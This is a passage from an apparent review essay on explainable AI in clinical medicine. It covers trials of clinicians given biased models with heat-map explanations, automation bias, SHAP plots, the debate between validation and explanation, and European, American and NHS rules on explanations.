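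Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to a model's help. They call the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "poorly understood", which seems a fair description of the evidence as a whole.

### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with both good and bad advice. The researchers recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and 457 completed at least one vignette. Each vignette described a real patient with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible, and a patient could have more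 than one of these causes.

All participants first saw two vignettes without a model. Six more came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen 226 participants also saw explanations of these predictions, while the other 231 did not. According to The Hospitalist, the remaining vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The participants were right 73.0% of the time without help. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away, with 95% confidence intervals.

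| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, accuracy improved by 1.5 points more in the group that saw explanations. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the explanations helped. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 2.3 points less in the group that saw explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or lowered accuracy slightly further. Even with explanations, clinicians were much less accurate with a biased model than with no model.

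The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives one example from a standard model and one from a biased model. In the standard model's map, colour covers the part of the lung with pneumonia. The biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, and its map highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age. Although the map correctly showed this shortcut, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

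This failure is more worrying than an unfaithful map would have been, because a better heat-map method might not have prevented it. Jabbour says in the university's article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A physician who sees colour on the collarbones has to work out that the model is estimating age and using it in place of signs of pneumonia. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had similar trouble recognising faulty dog-breed classifiers from the explanations.

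The trial is most relevant to deep Taylor decomposition, which also produces heat maps, but it did not compare explanation methods. The broad, diffuse highlights in the published examples look more like the coarse output of Grad-CAM than a detailed relevance map. With the positive-weight rule, the map might also have changed little from one diagnosis to another, giving the clinicians less information.

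The result is much weaker evidence about coefficients and Shapley values. A SHAP plot for a table of patient data could show that an age of 84 added 30 points to the risk of pneumonia. That would be easier to question than a highlighted bone, because the clinician would not have to guess which patient property the model had used. It would also be easy to accept, since older people get pneumonia more often. The trial did not include activation maximisation. A generated image of "pneumonia" would be the same for every patient, so clinicians could not have used it to spot a problem in a particular case.

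### Automation bias and confirmation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other information should lead a person to reject it. The drop of 11.3 points in Jabbour and colleagues' trial fits this pattern, because the same clinicians did better when they had only the patient's data. An explanation should help if it prompts a doctor to check the advice, but a doctor who sees reasons for the advice can also stop looking for reasons against it.

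Physicians are more likely to read too much into an explanation when it matches what they already suspect. Suppose a physician suspects pneumonia, and a classifier also predicts it and highlights the lower part of one lung. The physician feels more certain because the highlight is where they expected it. But the same highlight would also fit fluid in the lungs from heart failure, so it gives the physician little reason to prefer pneumonia.

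SHAP plots can reassure doctors in the same way. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers interviewed people who work in heart medicine. Many liked SHAP because it agreed with their experience. One clinician expected a blood marker of heart strain to be the most important feature and, on finding it at the top, said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such agreement shows only that the plot is plausible. Another clinician admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was, which shows that a plot can look right to someone who can't yet read it.

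For the same reason, a hurried doctor could overlook the mistyped stroke score described earlier. Stroke severity would come first on the plot, as it usually does after a stroke, so the doctor might accept a predicted risk that is far too high.

Researchers can test whether doctors read an explanation or merely notice that there is one by giving them a false one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, doctors chose an insulin dose without help, then with a model's suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. Doctors who use an explanation's content should gain less from a shuffled one. The test may be too easy because experts removed any shuffled items that could have described a plausible but rare case,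 and false explanations are most dangerous when they sound right.

HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the model when they saw explanations before forming their own view, and that the findings favour systems that ask for a diagnosis first. The neurosurgeons worked in this order. Diagnosing first records what doctors thought before the model influenced them, but it takes longer, and a doctor already committed to a wrong diagnosis may find it harder to accept good advice.

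### From vignettes to live care

Vignettes let researchers give many clinicians the same patient and decide in advance when the model will be wrong, but they can't reproduce the conditions on a ward. Half of the predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' trial came from a biased model. Clinicians who see that much bad advice may become suspicious, whereas those who have used a reliable system for a year may stop checking it, so the trial could underestimate automation bias. The trial could also overestimate this bias, because a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and might catch errors that someone reading a vignette would miss.

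Researchers also tend to choose cases in which the outcome is common. In the anaesthesia study, blood oxygen fell within five minutes after about a third of the tested moments, far more often than in ordinary surgery. How common the outcome is hardly affects the AUC, but it greatly affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose an anaesthetist anticipates 30% of the drops and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other moments. Over 1,000 moments, that gives about 100 correct warnings and 33 false ones if a third of the moments precede a drop, but 3 correct warnings and about 50 false ones if only 1% do. An anaesthetist who got that many false alarms would probably start to ignore the system, whatever explanation came with it.

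Simulations are more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis by reviewing their data and examining a mannequin. An experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for the next hour. An AI system gave the physicians recommendations and explained them. Some recommendations were unsafe, so the researchers could study how physicians behaved when following the advice would have harmed the patient.

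The 2025 survey of 31 studies found that most had fewer than 25 clinicians. With 457 participants, Jabbour and colleagues could estimate the effect of explanations on biased advice only to within about 5 percentage points either way. A trial of the same design with 25 participants would have a margin of roughly 21 points, so it could easily miss a large benefit or harm, and a null result would be weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

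Lundberg and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Prescience needed testing during live operations. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) find that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in their field, but that prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside. They list the lack of evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients as they are treated, as a critical gap. A hospital could help fill this gap by giving every anaesthetist the risk score, adding the SHAP explanation in a randomly chosen half of operations, and comparing how often patients' blood oxygen fell in the two groups.

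## Can an attribution justify a medical prediction?

Suppose a doctor reads the classifier's output for the invented 78-year-old woman and writes in her record, "High risk because of age and stroke severity." The doctor's only evidence is a predicted risk of 60% and a SHAP plot in which severity adds 19 points and age adds 9, though the note reads like an ordinary clinical judgement. Researchers disagree about how far such a plot can support the note. Some want hospitals to rely on tests of the classifier's accuracy, while others think doctors also need an explanation of each prediction.

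### The case for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias for decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous validation a more direct way to reach these goals, and they caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. Validation means comparing a classifier's predictions with what happened to patients, who can come from the same source as the training data (internal validation) or from elsewhere (external validation).

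They also distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. A doctor may know how a classifier reached its output and still have no reason to accept it. For example, the stroke classifier could rely on age and severity, as the plot shows, but give age twice the weight it should. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes the related criticism that work on explainable medical AI has neglected justification.

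In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues describe an explanation method as a second algorithm that approximates the classifier's outputs. Because the approximation is imperfect, the reasons given may not be those behind the prediction. A doctor who accepts them has only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the classifier works. Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. For example, a sepsis alarm might combine a network that reads clinical notes, a classifier of laboratory results and a rule for when to sound, so an investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations.

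Their description suits LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. It doesn't suit exact Shapley values, which summarise the classifier's own outputs for different sets of features, or deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the network's weights. But these techniques can also give a false impression of understanding, because two models can have the same Shapley values and still respond differently when a feature changes.

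Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, apply similar objections to the law. They argue that current methods can't guide people's actions or reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and so don't meet the standards for a legal requirement. In the version published in 2024, they say only that the methods often fail in these ways.

Babic and colleagues want transparency for some decisions. If a hospital uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of its few dialysis machines, they recommend a model that is interpretable from the start, even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. For detecting an abnormal heart rhythm, they think accuracy matters more than transparency.

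A broader argument for accuracy comes from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. They have also acted on convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. For many years, surgeons performed radical mastectomies, which remove the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Some philosophers conclude that careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is simple could lead to deaths.

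Defenders of this view also argue that the low predicted risk for asthma patients was correct under the care that hospitals gave them, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who can do without that care. On this reading, a hospital needs to define what a classifier is for and test it for that use, whether or not anyone can read its coefficients.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but an AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, and a good ranking may not improve their care. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors have the classifier with patients whose doctors don't. Babic and colleagues accept this and call for well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. A tablet also contains the same drug in every hospital, whereas a classifier's inputs depend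 on local scanners, laboratories and record-keeping. One successful trial might therefore be weak evidence of how the classifier will perform elsewhere.

### The case for explaining each prediction

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that leaving out explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. They argue for explanations in addition to validation, because even a validated classifier makes errors and a doctor needs some way to notice them.

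Amann and colleagues compare a classifier with a laboratory test. Doctors generally know which chemical reactions produce a blood result, but they can't explain why a particular sample gave the result it did. An attribution can show which features moved a single prediction, and an odd pattern may warn the doctor that this patient differs from those in the training data. Amann and colleagues expect this to help mainly with systematic errors, such as those affecting a group of people missing from the training data; random errors are much harder to spot.

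Amann and colleagues also note that patients can give informed consent only if they understand the main principles and risks of a procedure, and that a doctor may have to defend in court a decision to follow or overrule a recommendation. A patient may also care more about avoiding suffering than about living longer, while the doctor uses a system designed to prioritise survival. Amann and colleagues think explanations can help patients discover such a mismatch. An attribution seems poorly suited to this, because it lists the features behind a prediction and not the goal the developers chose. The doctor can instead tell the patient which outcome the classifier predicts.

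Amann and colleagues describe a network at Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-rays but had learned to recognise the machine used for patients in intensive care. They argue that explanations let developers find such faults before clinical validation. But they also report that the network performed far worse outside Mount Sinai, so external testing would have exposed the problem too. Explanations could still save time by revealing the fault earlier and showing developers what to fix.

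Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often use treatments nobody can fully explain, but they don't think this justifies leaving out an explanation when one is possible. Their argument works only if the explanation is useful. A positive-weight heat map that barely changes with the diagnosis will not help a doctor find a misdiagnosed patient.

The Berlin stroke study takes a similar position to Amann and colleagues, treating explanations as a supplement to validation. Vince Madai worked on both papers, so the agreement isn't independent.

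Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to Ghassemi and Babic. They grant that an explanation may not justify a classifier's output, but argue that it can help a doctor justify a decision that uses the output. The doctor would combine it with information about who built the system, how they tried to avoid bias and how reliable it has proved. Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on human experts even though experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. They also cite a study in which heat maps raised the accuracy of radiologists working with a classifier by 4.7 percentage points, although other trials with clinicians have had less encouraging results.

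In this account, much of the justification comes from information other than the attribution. If the hospital has tested the classifier on 2,000 of its own stroke patients and found its predictions accurate, the doctor already has a good reason to take a 60% risk seriously. The comparison with human experts is also incomplete, because the doctor can ask a colleague who mentions stroke severity whether she considered the patient's frailty, but can't use a SHAP plot to ask about something the classifier never received.

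Both sides want validation, so the main dispute is whether hospitals and regulators should also require explanations. The answer may depend on how much the system does alone. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act without a doctor, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Others would avoid the choice by using a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers this more promising than post hoc explanations or relying on accuracy alone. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, also defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

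A slightly less accurate system could help patients more if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right for 70% of patients. A black box is right for 85%, but doctors follow it for only half of their patients, chosen without regard to whether it is right, so their overall accuracy is 77.5%. A readable model is right for 80%, and doctors follow it for 90% of their patients, so their overall accuracy is 79%. With slightly different figures the black box would do better, so a hospital has to measure how its doctors use each system.

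### What the doctor's sentence claims

"High risk because of age and stroke severity" combines several claims, and the attribution directly supports only the first.

| Claim | What the attribution contributes | What else the doctor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and age account for most of the gap between her predicted risk and the reference | Direct support | The reference and the method used |
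| The predicted risk is accurate for patients like her | Nothing | Outcomes of patients with similar predictions |
| The prediction is right for her | A guide to which inputs to check | Her full history and an examination |
| Age and severity will cause a poor outcome | Nothing by itself | Medical knowledge and causal studies |
| A particular treatment will help her | Nothing | Evidence comparing outcomes with and without it |

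A version that stays within the evidence would be, "The classifier estimates a 60% risk of a poor outcome at three months, against an average of 28% for its reference patients. SHAP assigns 19 points of the difference to stroke severity and 9 to age." This wording is clumsy, but another doctor could check it. "Because" would also be acceptable if everyone understood it to refer to the classifier's calculation.

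Even this version depends on the reference and the technique. If the reference age were 85, "because of age" would be wrong. In the two-feature stroke model, Shapley values ranked severity first for her, while the w² rule ranked age first. Activation maximisation couldn't support any version of the sentence because it doesn't explain a real patient's prediction.

The hospital could check whether "high risk" is accurate by looking up 200 past patients with predicted risks between 55% and 65%. If 80 of them had a poor outcome, the observed risk was 40% and the classifier overestimates the risk. If 120 had a poor outcome, the classifier is accurate for the group, but it may still be wrong about her. For instance, its inputs don't include whether she could walk before the stroke. The attribution can prompt the doctor to look for facts like this, although a plain list of the classifier's seven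 inputs would probably work as well. Attributions are more useful for this when a classifier has hundreds of inputs and nobody has time to check them all.

The doctor's good grounds for believing that stroke severity affects recovery come from medical research, not the SHAP plot. The effect of age is less clear, since age may partly stand for frailty or for less intensive treatment of older patients. The treatment decision requires different evidence. Trying to remove the clot might lower a patient's risk from 60% to 40% if surgeons can reach it, but leave the risk at 60% if they can't. If the classifier has no information about the clot's position, the attributions could be identical in both cases.

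Earlier research has established that age and severity predict outcomes after a stroke, so a doctor could write the original sentence without using a classifier. A good reason for a decision need not be the reason that produced it. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but really fears what it would do to his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but he would still reject the proposal if money became available. Similarly, if the stroke classifier actually relied on which ward had admitted the woman, correcting a mistake in her severity score would not change its prediction. The doctor's stated reason would be medically sound, but it would not help anyone predict how the classifier behaves, which requires a faithful explanation.

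### Patients' questions and objections

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, start from what patients might ask. Whether an explanation is good depends on what puzzles the person asking. "Probably because you have smoked heavily for years" can be a good answer to a patient who asks why he has lung cancer, even though a biologist could give a deeper one about mutations. They discuss three kinds of puzzlement, and an attribution addresses each only in part.

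If a patient wants to know how certain a diagnosis is, she needs to hear how accurate the system is and why the doctor followed its advice. A patient surprised by the diagnosis may want to know why it is one disease and not another, and a list of features supporting the first disease doesn't explain that. A suspicious patient may want a second opinion more than an explanation, or may ask who built the system, who profits from it, and whether anyone has tested it on people like her.

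SHAP and LIME both explain individual predictions, so Ploug and Holm understate current methods when they describe them as mostly explaining a system in general. Ploug and Holm's larger point still holds, because an individual attribution doesn't answer the suspicious patient's questions. It can help her challenge a prediction if it refers to something she knows to be wrong. For example, if a plot gives a large contribution to a blood test she never had, she has good reason to ask the hospital to check her record.

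### European law

An attribution is not sufficient to justify a prediction under any of the rules and proposals discussed below. Most of them concern whether people can understand and challenge the use of a system, not whether its output is right.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Organisations that make such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have argued for years about whether this creates a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Brain Diseases*, a 2024 review, presents the right as settled, whereas Ploug and Holm say it takes a charitable reading of the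 text to find one.

A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025 strengthened the case for such a right. In a dispute about credit scoring, the court held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a particular result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that an organisation might meet the requirement by explaining how far different data would have led to a different result. Running the classifier again with altered data would provide this, but a Shapley value doesn't, as the example of the 43-year-old heart patient showed.

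Many medical decisions may fall outside these GDPR provisions because a doctor makes the final choice. The boundary is uncertain, however, because the same court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling was not about medicine, but similar reasoning might apply to a risk score that a hospital routinely followed.

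The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a more explicit right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain the main elements of a decision and the role an AI system played in it, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems in a particular list of high-risk uses, which in health include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, setting health insurance prices and prioritising emergency patients. Most software that reads scans or predicts the outcome of a stroke counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, not because it is on that list. Article 86 does not normally cover such software, so the woman's daughter probably couldn't use the article to demand an explanation of the 60%.

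Article 13 of the Act covers both groups. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An attribution could contribute to this, but the article does not prescribe any explanation method, and the Act has separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear when patients can rely on it.

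### The American test for decision support

In the United States, explanations can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA issued revised guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

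A SHAP plot might help a stroke classifier meet this condition, but it would leave out much of what a doctor needs for an independent review. The FDA's guidance also asks developers to describe the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation in plain language. A doctor who sees that severity added 19 points still doesn't know whether 19 was reasonable. An X-ray classifier can't qualify for the exemption even with a heat map, because the law separately excludes software that analyses medical images from the exemption.

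Meeting the conditions exempts the software from device regulation, but doesn't mean the FDA has found its predictions accurate. Device regulation doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market on the basis of substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. A classifier could therefore reach the market by either route without the kind of trial that critics of explainability want.

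### Proposals for NHS safety cases

England's National Health Service has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They require a hazard log and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the standards do not define how to document an AI system's interpretability. He proposes adding SHAP values, heat maps and similar outputs to the existing documents. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and his proposal is not NHS policy. His worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm, so there is no evidence yet that the proposal would prevent harm.

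Some of its uses for attributions are sensible. A ranking of features could show that a sepsis alarm depends heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test, and the hospital could record this as a hazard. Gigiu also suggests watching for changes in attributions after a system enters use. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units, so that a normal value changes from 1 to 88. The jump in creatinine's contribution could alert the hospital, although a simple range check on incoming values would catch the error more directly.

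The proposal is weaker where it uses SHAP or LIME to check that a model's reasoning matches clinical expectations. This tests whether the reasoning is plausible, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass. A safety case for the stroke classifier could include the woman's attribution as an example of how the system works, but it would still need outcomes from the hospital's patients to show that a predicted risk of 60% is accurate. Gigiu's framework does not remove the need for this data, since he presents explanations as one form of evidence alongside statistical validation, bias checks and monitoring.
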